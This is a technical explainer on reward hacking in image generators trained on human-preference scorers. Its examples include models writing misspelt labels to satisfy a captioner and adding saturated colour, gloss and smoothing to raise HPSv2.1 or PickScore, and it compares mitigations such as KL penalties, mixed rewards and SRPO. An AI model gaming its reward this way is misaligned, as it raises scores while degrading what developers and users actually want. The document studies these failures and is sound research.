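# Proxy features that generative models exploit when optimising preference-based rewards

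## How a preference becomes a reward, and why a cheap feature can win

Generative models produce images, speech and other media from a prompt. Developers first train such a model to imitate a large collection of existing work. Because the model will imitate mediocre work too, they often add a second round of training on human preferences. In this round, a program called a scorer gives each output a number, the reward, and training adjusts the model to raise it. The reward is meant to measure an intended property, something the developers want more of, such as beauty, realism or a felt emotion. Other features can also raise the reward, and some are much easier to produce, such as saturated colour in a picture or an acoustic artefact in a speech recording. When training raises the reward through such a feature while the intended property stalls or gets worse, researchers call this reward hacking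 or reward exploitation, and the feature is called a proxy feature.

In an early case, Black, Janner and colleagues (*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, to follow its prompts more closely without any human labels. They used LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures in text, to describe each generated image briefly. The reward was the similarity in meaning between that description and the prompt, measured by a text metric called BERTScore. In the main runs, they used prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" and asked LLaVA what was happening in each image, and the pictures came to match their prompts much better.

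In a counting experiment, the prompts had the form "n animals", so a high reward should have required an image of n animals. The trained model instead wrote text on the images. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, the established term for lettering that overrides the rest of an image when a machine interprets it. They offer it as an illustration and don't report how often it happened. Both models are long obsolete, but the example is a good starting point because the failure is easy to explain. The model was meant to draw the correct number of turtles, but the reward depended on a text description of the picture, and adding a misspelt label was an easier way to get the right description than drawing two fewer turtles.

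### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, and its successors work on much the same principle. Training starts from a real image $x_0$ with a caption $c$. The training program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into the image, in an amount that depends on a randomly drawn step number $t$, and a neural network has to predict the noise from the mixture. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

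$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(a_t x_0+b_t\epsilon,\;t,\;c)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ fix the proportions of picture and noise, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.

To make a picture, the sampler starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of that estimate, and repeats. Clark, Vicol and colleagues used 50 of these steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). At each step, the network usually runs once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. This is called classifier-free guidance, and users can adjust its strength. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

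The model produces a different image from the same prompt when the starting noise changes, so for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over images. We write $p_0(x)$ for the distribution of the base model, before any preference training. Preference training shifts probability among images, so some that $p_0$ rarely produced become common and others disappear.

### From votes to a score

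The usual raw material is a vote between two images made for the same prompt. *OneReward* (2025), a paper on image editing and generation, describes the standard way of turning such votes into a scorer, which rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each image $x$ has a hidden score $r(c,x)$ for the prompt $c$, and the probability that a voter picks image A over image B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

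$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r(c,A)}}{e^{r(c,A)}+e^{r(c,B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(c,A)-r(c,B))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The scorer is a neural network that computes $r$. Training adjusts its weights to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P(\text{winner beats loser})$ over all pairs.

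That loss does not account for why a voter chose an image. If the winning images in the data tend to have better hands and also tend to be brighter, then brightness helps predict the votes, and a network that scores brighter images higher gets a lower loss than one that ignores brightness. Brightness is also easy to evaluate from pixels, while the quality of hands is hard to evaluate. The score has no fixed zero, because adding the same constant to the scores of all images for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged.

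Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the votes for *Pick-a-Pic* through a web app. Users typed their own prompts, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie, after which a new image replaced the loser. The researchers trained a scorer, PickScore, on 583,747 of these choices by 4,375 people. They started from CLIP-H, a version of CLIP, which uses one network for text and another for images to turn a caption and its matching picture into nearby vectors. PickScore scores an image by taking the dot product of its vector and the prompt's vector, then scaling the result. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. Users could choose an image for any reason, so the votes mix beauty, faithfulness to the prompt and other qualities. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes favours a better-looking image over one that follows the prompt more closely.

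Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected the preference data for ImageReward more deliberately. They recruited annotators through a data company and gave them written guidelines. The annotators rated every image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine images made for each prompt. The rankings yielded 136,892 pairs. ImageReward uses BLIP to combine text and image features, and a small final network reduces them to one number. Xu and colleagues found that the model overfitted quickly, so they froze part of it.

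In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) created HPSv2 by fine-tuning CLIP on 798,090 human choices, more than in any earlier dataset of the kind. According to the *HPS v2* repository, a 2024 update, HPSv2.1, used higher-quality data, and users should compare scores only between images for the same prompt.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is older and simpler. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, trained it on ratings from 1 to 10 rather than on pairs, and many of the ratings were answers to the question of how much the rater liked an image. The data were 176,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures, 15,000 rated logos, and 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site. The predictor is a linear formula applied to the image's CLIP vector and does not use the prompt. Some larger networks Schuhmann tried predicted the ratings slightly better, but he chose the linear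 one because the images it ranked highest looked best to him. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it on pictures that this predictor had rated 5 or higher, so the predictor had already shaped the base model before any reward training.

How well do these scorers predict votes? The HPS v2 repository gives the percentage of choices that each one gets right, for the original test images and for a second set from ten better generators:

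| Judge | Original test images | Images from ten better generators |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 76.8 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 67.8 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3 | 73.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 84.1 | 74.8 |
| One human | 78.1 | 65.4 |

The top left figure is the odd one. A linear formula with no access to the prompt predicted more than three quarters of the votes, nearly as many as a single person did. In that dataset, looks alone went a long way towards deciding the winner. (Some of the generators in it were weak, which will have made many choices easy.)

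All the scores are lower in the right-hand column, including the human's, so part of the drop must come from closer comparisons. The aesthetic predictor drops the most, almost to chance. Newer images are still hard for the older scorers. MizzenAI's *HPSv3* (2025), which replaced CLIP with the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, reports accuracies of 65.6% for PickScore, 65.3% for HPSv2 and 58.6% for ImageReward on the dataset released with it.

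People also disagree with one another, which limits what a single score can capture. Two of Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, despite shared guidelines. Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and coworkers to guess app users' choices without knowing what the users had in mind. On a measure that gives half credit around ties, the guessers scored 68.0%, compared with 70.5% for PickScore and 56.8% for random guessing. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) still uses these votes to study how tastes differ, fitting a separate reward to each of the 631 most active users in the dataset. A scorer for general use averages over these differences, so features that please many people a little count for more in its scores than features that matter a great deal to a few.

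A scorer's accuracy figure covers only the pairs in a test set, all from models not yet trained against that scorer. It doesn't measure how well the scorer judges the images that such training produces, which exist because the scorer rates them highly.

### Three ways to train on preferences

The most direct method uses reward gradients. Because a scorer is a neural network, one can compute how its output would change with every pixel of the image, trace that dependence back through the denoising steps, and adjust the generator's weights to raise the score. Xu and colleagues introduced an early version, ReFL, alongside ImageReward. They found that in a 40-step generation, the scores of good and bad images are indistinguishable up to about step 15 and clearly separate after step 30. ReFL therefore stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished picture from there, scores it,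 and sends the gradient back through that one step. Using only the last step made training unstable. Training also retains some of the original denoising loss to slow overfitting.

Clark and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, sent the gradient through the whole chain of 50 steps, then found that using only the last step or the last few worked better, because gradients through long chains tend to explode. Their method raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning of Black and colleagues. Applied to HPSv2, it raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score from 0.270 to 0.354. The best ordinary model they listed on that benchmark scored 0.279, so Stable Diffusion 1.4 had trailed that model by 0.009 and now led it by 0.075, about eight times as much. It is hard to believe that its pictures improved that much, and one of the team's own comparisons gives a reason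 for doubt. When they trained on PickScore and used HPSv2 as a held-out scorer, meaning one used only to check the trained model, HPSv2 rose to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, needs no gradient from the scorer, only its number. It comes from the training of language models. For each prompt the generator produces a group of images, and the advantage of image $i$ is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

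$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four images score 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.33. The mean is 0.30, the standard deviation is about 0.019, and the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training then makes the denoising steps behind the fourth image more probable and those behind the first two less probable. It can do this because the sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, so each step is a draw from a bell curve centred on the network's estimate, and its probability is easy to compute. Black and colleagues had used the same idea in 2023, but with a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt instead of the group's.

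Dividing by the standard deviation also stretches a tiny gap in score to the same size as a large one. If all four images have the wrong number of turtles, the count contributes nothing to the differences between them, and the advantage comes entirely from whatever does differ, perhaps the lighting.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on pairs of chosen and rejected images, without a separate scorer to exploit. It raises the probability of the chosen image relative to the rejected one, measured against the base model. But it still learns from the same kind of votes, so if the chosen images are brighter on the whole, DPO makes the generator's images brighter.

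### What makes a feature a proxy

A proxy feature raises the reward and correlates with the intended property in the scorer's training data, but can increase without that property. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes exploiting such features as amplifying surface traits that correlate with high scores but do not cause success at the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues expect this to worsen under strong optimisation, which pushes outputs into regions where the scorer had few training examples. Lettering fits the definition if pictures containing the words "six turtles" usually had captions about six turtles in LLaVA's training data, which seems likely.

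A rewarded feature may be part of the intended property rather than a proxy for it. Colour, for example, may well be part of what makes a picture beautiful, in which case a scorer that rewards it is partly right. Whether a feature belongs to the intended property depends on what the developers want. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred images made with a guidance strength of 9 to those made with 3, although high guidance makes a set of images resemble real ones less by the standard statistical measure. Developers who want appealing pictures should count the stronger guidance as a gain, but they have reason to count it as a loss if they want realism.

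Training can also damage a model. Black and colleagues saw image quality collapse after one round of a simpler training method when they left guidance out of the training step. They suspected that the guidance strength no longer suited the altered network. No scorer had rewarded the bad images. This kind of damage lowers the reward along with image quality, whereas a proxy feature appears because it raises the reward.

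A suspected proxy can be tested by raising that feature alone and checking whether people who judge the intended property agree with the score. To test saturation as a proxy for beauty, a researcher could increase the saturation of a few hundred generated images by a fixed amount, change nothing else, score both versions of each image, and ask people which is more beautiful. If the score rises and people prefer the more saturated version, saturation is acting as a component of beauty, at least over that range. If people are indifferent or prefer the original despite the higher score, saturation is a proxy that the scorer is biased towards.

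The question has to name the property, because asking people which picture they like better repeats the vote that trained the scorer and may reproduce its bias. The size of the change also matters, since a modest increase can pass where a large one fails. Some features are hard to change on their own. When Black and colleagues trained for prompt faithfulness, nearly all their animal pictures drifted towards a cartoon style, which nobody had asked for. They suggested that pictures of animals on bicycles in the original training data are mostly cartoons, or that LLaVA has less trouble with simple drawings. Deciding between these explanations would require a photograph and a cartoon of the same scene, with the same content.

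With the aesthetic predictor the evidence for a bias is stronger, though indirect. Training on it turned naturalistic animals into artistic drawings. When Clark and colleagues searched for the prompt wording that scored highest on it, the winner asked for a beautiful oil painting in golden light. The supplement to *HPSv3* (2025) likewise reports that an open-source aesthetic model strongly favoured oil paintings, in a way that may not match human taste. (Colour has biases of its own, which differ between scorers.)

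### The KL penalty and the price of a feature

Developers have a standard precaution against all this. They subtract from the reward a cost for moving away from the base model, which Wang and colleagues give as part of the usual objective:

$$\text{maximise over } p:\quad \mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]$$

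The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the trained distribution $p$ equals $p_0$, and grows as $p$ favours images that the base model would seldom make. The number $\beta$ sets the price. One can solve this exactly. Put both terms under one expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Divide it by its total $Z$ and call the result $p^*$:

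$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)+\beta\log Z$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $p=p^*$. The ideal result of penalised training is the base model with every image reweighted by the exponential of its reward. DPO builds on this result. Solving for the reward gives $r(x)=\beta\log(p^*(x)/p_0(x))+\beta\log Z$, and the unknown $Z$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because the formula contains only reward differences. This leaves a loss in terms of the generator's own probabilities.

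To see what the reweighting does to a single feature, suppose that an image has numerical features $f_1, f_2, \dots$, that these vary independently across the base model's output, each following a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and that the reward is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i f_i$. Multiplying a bell curve by $e^{w_i f_i/\beta}$ gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean moved by

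$$\frac{w_i\,\sigma_i^2}{\beta}$$

Optimisation shifts a feature's mean in proportion to the feature's reward weight and the square of its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ under the base model. In this setting, a feature is cheap when the base model already varies a lot in it, because moving its mean by a distance $d$ adds $d^2/(2\sigma_i^2)$ to the KL divergence.

In a constructed example of how this can go wrong, the intended feature $f_1$ has weight 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the proxy $f_2$ has weight 0.3 and standard deviation 2. Both features start with a mean of zero. An image's true value is $f_1-0.1f_2^2$, so the proxy does harm in proportion to its square. The scorer does not measure this true value.

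| $\beta$ | Shift in intended feature | Shift in proxy | Change in reward | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.6 | +0.305 | +0.089 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 | +0.61 | +0.106 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | +1.22 | −0.076 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4.8 | +2.44 | −1.304 |

At $\beta=1$, the intended feature adds 0.25 to the reward and the proxy adds $0.3\times1.2=0.36$. The true value gains 0.25 from the intended feature and loses $0.1\times1.2^2=0.144$ to the proxy, a net gain of 0.106. Halving the penalty weight $\beta$ doubles both shifts. The reward gain also doubles, to 1.22, but the harm from the proxy quadruples, leaving the true value 0.076 below where it started. The proxy has less than a third of the intended feature's weight in the reward, but it contributes more than half of the reward gain because moving it by one unit incurs a sixteenth of the penalty.

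A stronger KL penalty shrinks both shifts, but the ratio between them is 4.8 at every value of $\beta$, so in this model the penalty limits the damage from a proxy but cannot remove the proxy. Black and colleagues cited earlier work suggesting that such penalties may do no more than early stopping does. They left the penalty out and chose the last version of each model before it visibly began to deteriorate. In one check, they trained on ImageReward and tracked the held-out LAION score, which was falling within 25,000 reward queries for the prompt "four wolves in the park".

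Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, used PickScore as the held-out scorer, and compared three remedies. These were a KL penalty, early stopping, and scaling down the weight changes after training, which blends the trained model with the base model. Scaling gave the highest PickScore for a given HPSv2 score. This is useful evidence about the trade-off between the two scores, but both scorers are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP network and may well share biases.

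The example makes the two features independent in the base model, although a proxy by definition correlates with the intended property somewhere in the data. If their correlation in the base model were 0.5, the shifts at $\beta=0.5$ would be 0.8 and 3.4, and the true value would fall by 0.356 rather than 0.076, because increasing the intended feature would also increase the proxy. The example also assumes linear scores, which real scores are not. Saturation has a ceiling, and a scorer's response may flatten, reverse or, far from the training images, do something nobody has measured. Bell curves of fixed width also cannot represent a loss of variety, yet Clark and colleagues saw models trained on the aesthetic score end up producing nearly the same picture repeatedly. Nor does a small shift in a smoothly varying feature describe the appearance of lettering above a group of turtles.

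Finally, $p^*$ is where training would end if it ran to completion with the penalty in place. Many runs have no penalty, so $\beta$ is zero and the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring image. The model that such a run actually produces depends on the learning rate, the method and when the developer stops training.

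## Colour, gloss and smooth skin: training FLUX on a preference score

Stable Diffusion 1.4 was weak enough that training on a preference score could improve it in several ways. In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained it on the preference score HPSv2.1 with a version of GRPO that they had adapted to image and video generators. The model's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompts describe, rose from 0.421 to 0.521. The same training raised the HPSv2.1 score of FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger open generator, from 0.304 to 0.372, but lowered its GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. Xue and colleagues also found that pictures from models trained on HPSv2.1 alone tended to look "oily".

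Shen, Li and colleagues, a group at Tencent and two universities, studied this problem in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (September 2025). They trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 by several methods, had people rate the pictures, and proposed a remedy called semantic relative preference optimisation (SRPO).

### The biases they name

Shen and colleagues say that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple, and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. They present these biases in their introduction as known facts and report no measurements of them. They also say that scorers in general favour smooth pictures with little detail, citing earlier work by two other groups.

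*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claims about red and purple, also without a measurement. It discusses SRPO in the same paragraph, so this may not be an independent observation.

Researchers who trained models on these scorers and looked at the results provide looser support. When Clark and colleagues trained separate models on HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION predictor with the same 45 animal prompts, the HPSv2 model generally produced more colourful and less photographic pictures. Xue and colleagues saw FLUX's pictures grow brighter and more detailed over 300 rounds of training on HPSv2.1. The added detail doesn't fit the claim that scorers favour low detail. In *GARDO* (2025), ordinary GRPO training of FLUX on HPSv2 also added unnecessary and sometimes unwanted detail. A scorer could give lower scores to fine natural texture and still reward ornament, but none of these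 experiments tests the two separately.

What Shen and colleagues did measure is how people rated the pictures after training.

### What the raters found

Shen and colleagues took 500 prompts, 125 from each of the four categories in the HPSv2 benchmark, and had five people rate each model's picture for every prompt. The raters came from a pool of ten annotators, whom three experts trained and checked. They rated realism, detail, faithfulness to the prompt and aesthetic quality on a four-level scale from "fail" to "excellent". The table gives the percentage of excellent ratings. Shen and colleagues wrote their own implementations of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, the most efficient of Clark and colleagues' methods. Direct-Align is SRPO's training procedure with the ordinary HPSv2.1 reward.

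| Model | HPSv2.1 score | Realism, % | Aesthetics, % | Overall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

DanceGRPO raised the preference score from 0.289 to 0.297, while the share of pictures rated excellent for realism fell from 8.2% to 5.3%. This is reward exploitation, although the fall is modest. With 2,500 ratings per model, the 2.9-point drop is about four standard errors if all the ratings are independent, but just under two if the five people rating each picture always agree.

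Raters called SRPO's images excellent for realism nearly five times as often as the base model's, but the average HPSv2.1 score did not change. Either HPSv2.1 does not detect what the raters were responding to, or other changes in the images offset its effect on the score.

DRaFT-LV's score rose almost as much as DanceGRPO's, but its realism rating did not change. Shen and colleagues write that methods optimising the reward directly fell short of the base model in realism, which is true of the other three but not of DRaFT-LV.

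The DanceGRPO model in this comparison also gained only 0.008 in reward, far less than the 0.068 that Xue and colleagues got with the same generator and scorer. The reason for the gap is unclear, since Shen and colleagues followed the official settings, but a DanceGRPO model with the full gain might well have looked worse to the raters.

To rate realism, the raters looked for oily surfaces, oversaturated colours, odd highlights along edges and overly even texture, and lowered a picture's rating by one level for each fault it showed compared with the other pictures. The ratings therefore measure the suspected proxy features directly, but the percentages are relative, since one very realistic model in the set can lower the others' ratings. SRPO also had an advantage over the other methods, because only its reward included words for realism.

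Shen and colleagues also tested whether asking FLUX for a realistic photo would work as well as training it. They put realism words in front of 200 photographic prompts for the untrained model. SRPO still did clearly better without the extra words.

### Why the last steps invite tricks with texture and colour

Shen and colleagues partly blame the choice of denoising step used for training. ReFL trains on a random late step, while DRaFT-LV trains only on the last one. To reduce the variance of its gradients, DRaFT-LV adds a little fresh noise to the finished image more than once and combines the resulting gradients.

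FLUX mixes picture and noise along a straight line, so at noise level $t$ the mixture is $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$. From this mixture and the network's noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta$, one can predict the finished picture in a single step:

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-t\,\epsilon_\theta}{1-t}$$

FLUX's network predicts the difference between noise and picture, which can be converted to an estimate of the noise. If that estimate changes by some amount, the predicted picture changes by $t/(1-t)$ times as much. Near the end of denoising, at $t=0.05$, that factor is about 0.05. The layout is already present in the noisy image, and the network can alter each pixel only slightly, so a gradient taken here is unlikely to add a missing turtle or repair a hand. But small changes across many pixels can warm the colours, smooth the skin or brighten an edge, and if the scorer rewards those changes, training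 will produce them.

At $t=0.95$ the factor is 19. The network can now influence the whole composition, but every error in its estimate is also multiplied by 19, and the predicted picture is blurred in a way the scorer never saw in training. ReFL therefore scores the prediction later in denoising. Running all the remaining steps would avoid the blur, but then the gradients tend to explode.

Direct-Align gets round this with a trick. It starts from a finished picture $x_0$ and adds noise $\epsilon$ that the training program has drawn itself and therefore knows. Subtracting all of the known noise would return the original picture exactly, but the network would have played no part and would learn nothing. So the program lets the network estimate a small portion $\Delta$ of the noise and uses the known noise for the rest:

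$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\Delta\,\epsilon_\theta-(t-\Delta)\,\epsilon}{1-t}=x_0+\frac{\Delta}{1-t}\,(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta)$$

Substituting the definition of $x_t$ gives the right-hand side. The network's error is now multiplied by $\Delta/(1-t)$. At $t=0.95$ and $\Delta=0.025$, one of the values that Shen and colleagues illustrate, this factor is 0.5 instead of 19. The scorer receives something close to a real picture, and the gradient still reaches the network at a very noisy step.

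Shen and colleagues show that the method recovers the coarse structure of a picture from the noisiest 5% of the process, and a nearly indistinguishable copy at 25%. Most of this recovery comes from noise the program already knew, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The factor that shrinks the error also shrinks the network's influence. Whether the early gradients are useful for training has to be judged from what the trained model produces.

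In a separate test, three models were trained using Direct-Align with PickScore as the reward, one on the noisiest quarter of the denoising process, one on the last quarter and one on the whole process. For each of 200 prompts, annotators saw the three models' images together and judged whether any looked too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. If so, they marked the worst one as hacked. They marked images from the model trained on the last quarter much more often, and still marked those from the model trained on the whole process fairly often.

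This is decent evidence that late training makes these flaws worse, at least with PickScore. It cannot show that early training avoids them, because annotators marked only the worst of three pictures. If all three were too smooth, two would go unmarked.

Other results suggest that the choice of steps is not the main cause. Direct-Align trains the early steps and gives less weight to the late ones, but with the ordinary reward its realism rating was 5.9%, below the base model's 8.2%. DRaFT-LV trains only the last step and lost no realism. DanceGRPO trains on a random 60% of all steps and still produces oily pictures.

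Clark and colleagues had also found that training on the last step affects earlier steps too. This happens because the same network handles every step. They stored what the model had learned in add-on weights, which they could switch on for part of the process. The pictures changed substantially only when these weights were active for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps, and it helped to have them on early.

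Shen and colleagues discuss this more openly in the notes to their code, where they advise anyone porting the method to turn off the part that supplies the penalty and check for reward hacking. If it appears, the rest of the method is probably working correctly. This advice suggests that Direct-Align needs something else to prevent reward hacking.

### Scoring the same picture under two descriptions

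That something is a change to the text. Like PickScore, HPSv2.1 takes the dot product of the picture's vector, $f_{img}(x)$, and the prompt's vector, $C$. Shen and colleagues score each picture twice, with different control words in front of the prompt. $C_1$ is the vector for the wanted description, such as "Realistic photo" followed by the prompt, and $C_2$ is the vector for an unwanted one, such as "CG Render" followed by the prompt. The reward is the difference:

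$$r(x)=f_{img}(x)\cdot C_1-f_{img}(x)\cdot C_2=f_{img}(x)\cdot(C_1-C_2)$$

Suppose that extra saturation moves the picture's vector by $d$. The score under the wanted description changes by $d\cdot C_1$, the score under the unwanted one by $d\cdot C_2$, and the reward by $d\cdot(C_1-C_2)$. If the extra saturation changes both scores equally, the reward stays the same and training doesn't push the model to add colour.

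If they don't, some bias survives. In this invented example, extra saturation always adds 0.03 to the score under "Realistic photo", but its effect under "CG Render" varies:

| Picture | Score as "Realistic photo" | Score as "CG Render" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Saturated, equal bias | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Saturated, larger bias under "CG Render" | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
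| Saturated, smaller bias under "CG Render" | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

If the bias is the same under both prompts, the reward stays at 0.03. If the bias is larger under "CG Render", saturation lowers the reward, so training removes colour and may continue to do so after the picture looks natural. If it is smaller, saturation still raises the reward, by a large amount relative to the original reward.

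Shen and colleagues justify the subtraction by saying that the bias comes mainly from the image side of the scorer, because no gradient passes through the text side. The text stays fixed while the picture changes, but the text vector determines which changes raise the score. The bias can therefore differ from one description to another, and finding out by how much requires measurement.

They also computed the contrast between "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" for every model. For DanceGRPO, which had trained on the plain score, it fell from the base model's 0.463 to 0.414, so the features that DanceGRPO added made its pictures look more like computer graphics to the scorer. This corresponds to the third row of the example, in which the subtraction penalises the feature as well as cancelling a bias. That penalty probably explains why SRPO moved so far towards realism instead of staying where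 it started. However, the contrast is an imperfect measure of realism, because ReFL scored 0.470, above the base model, yet raters found its pictures less realistic.

The subtraction also removes useful parts of the reward. If the prompt asks for a dog, a visible dog raises both scores, so most of that gain cancels. The reward then measures little of how well the picture follows the prompt. In Shen and colleagues' results, GenEval fell only slightly, from 0.678 to 0.665, but their training run took only about ten minutes on 32 graphics processors, which left the model little time to drift.

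They suggest a variant that keeps more of the original score:

$$r(x)=f_{img}(x)\cdot\big((1-k)\,C_2+k\,C_1\big)=f_{img}(x)\cdot\big(C_1+(k-1)(C_1-C_2)\big)$$

For $k$ above 1, this is the score under the wanted description plus extra weight on the contrast. The dog still affects the score, and any shared bias remains at full strength because the weights on $C_1$ and $C_2$ add up to one. A larger $k$ can make the contrast outweigh that bias but never cancels it.

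The main version of SRPO computes the wanted score after removing a portion of the estimated noise, and the unwanted score after adding a portion. Adding noise instead of removing it flips the sign of the gradient, which turns the unwanted score into a penalty. The developer can then apply the reward and penalty at different noise levels and weight them separately. Simply subtracting the unwanted score from the wanted one gave slightly less realism and texture in the SRPO paper's comparison, but remained competitive.

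Because the weights are separate, cancellation depends partly on tuning. The code's notes recommend making one penalty weight slightly larger than the corresponding reward weight if colours come out too saturated. This is sensible, but it means that a person is correcting the colour by hand, based on how the pictures look.

### DanceGRPO's mix of two scorers

Xue and colleagues had dealt with the oily look differently, by adding a second reward, the CLIP score, which is the similarity between picture and prompt according to a CLIP model. Because the two scores have different scales, they computed each picture's advantage separately for each scorer and added the results. A glossy picture with an advantage of 1.6 from HPSv2.1 and −0.9 from CLIP would total 0.7, so training would still encourage it, but less than with HPSv2.1 alone.

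Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, later retrained DanceGRPO with both rewards. Their results differ from the original ones in an important respect:

| Model | Tested by | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Xue and colleagues | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 | Xue and colleagues | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
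| Trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | Xue and colleagues | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Chen and colleagues | 0.310 | 0.315 | 0.663 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 | Chen and colleagues | 0.361 | 0.293 | 0.522 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | Chen and colleagues | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.581 |

CLIP scores are comparable only within each group's results. In the original experiment, the mixed reward reduced the gain in HPSv2.1 by about two fifths and raised GenEval above the base model's score. In the retraining, GenEval recovered only part of its loss, and the CLIP score fell even though it was one of the rewards. The results in *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) are closer to the original, with a CLIP score of 0.375 for training on HPSv2.1 alone and 0.389 for the mix. The mixed reward usually improves prompt faithfulness, but how much seems to depend on details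 of the set-up.

Xue and colleagues show examples in which the mixed reward kept pictures more natural. They also report that artists who compared FLUX's images for 240 prompts before and after training consistently preferred the trained version. Shen and colleagues' raters preferred the original FLUX to the DanceGRPO version, but that version had been trained on HPSv2.1 alone.

Mixing scorers cancels a bias only if the scorers' biases oppose each other and are weighted in the right proportion. Suppose extra saturation changes HPSv2.1 by +0.03 and CLIP by −0.01, while extra gloss changes HPSv2.1 by +0.02 and leaves CLIP unchanged. Giving CLIP three times the weight of HPSv2.1 cancels the reward for saturation, but no weight on CLIP will cancel the reward for gloss. Shen and colleagues object that mixing scorers offsets one bias with another, such as CLIP's tendency towards underexposure and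 HPSv2.1's towards oversaturation, and changes only the size of the reward, not its direction. Taken literally, the claim about direction is wrong, because adding two different gradients generally gives a new direction.

SRPO instead depends on the same scorer having the same bias under two descriptions. That seems easier to arrange, since both scores come from one network and the prompts differ by only a few words.

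### Choosing the words

Someone still has to choose those words, and the method works only as well as the scorer has learned what they mean. Shen and colleagues tried various styles and found that words common in HPSv2's training data gave much better control. "Painting", the most frequent, worked best. "Cyberpunk" is rarer, and training towards it produced grid-like artefacts. Raters mostly judged the results no better than the base model's. The model seems to have learned a new proxy feature, one that the scorer associates with the word but that has little to do with the style.

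The trained model also needed the style word in the prompt for "Renaissance". Shen and colleagues got better results for some rare styles by combining them with common terms, such as "Renaissance-style" with "oil painting". They acknowledge that some control words fall outside what the scorer has learned, and that the scorer's vectors for others may push training in an unintended direction.

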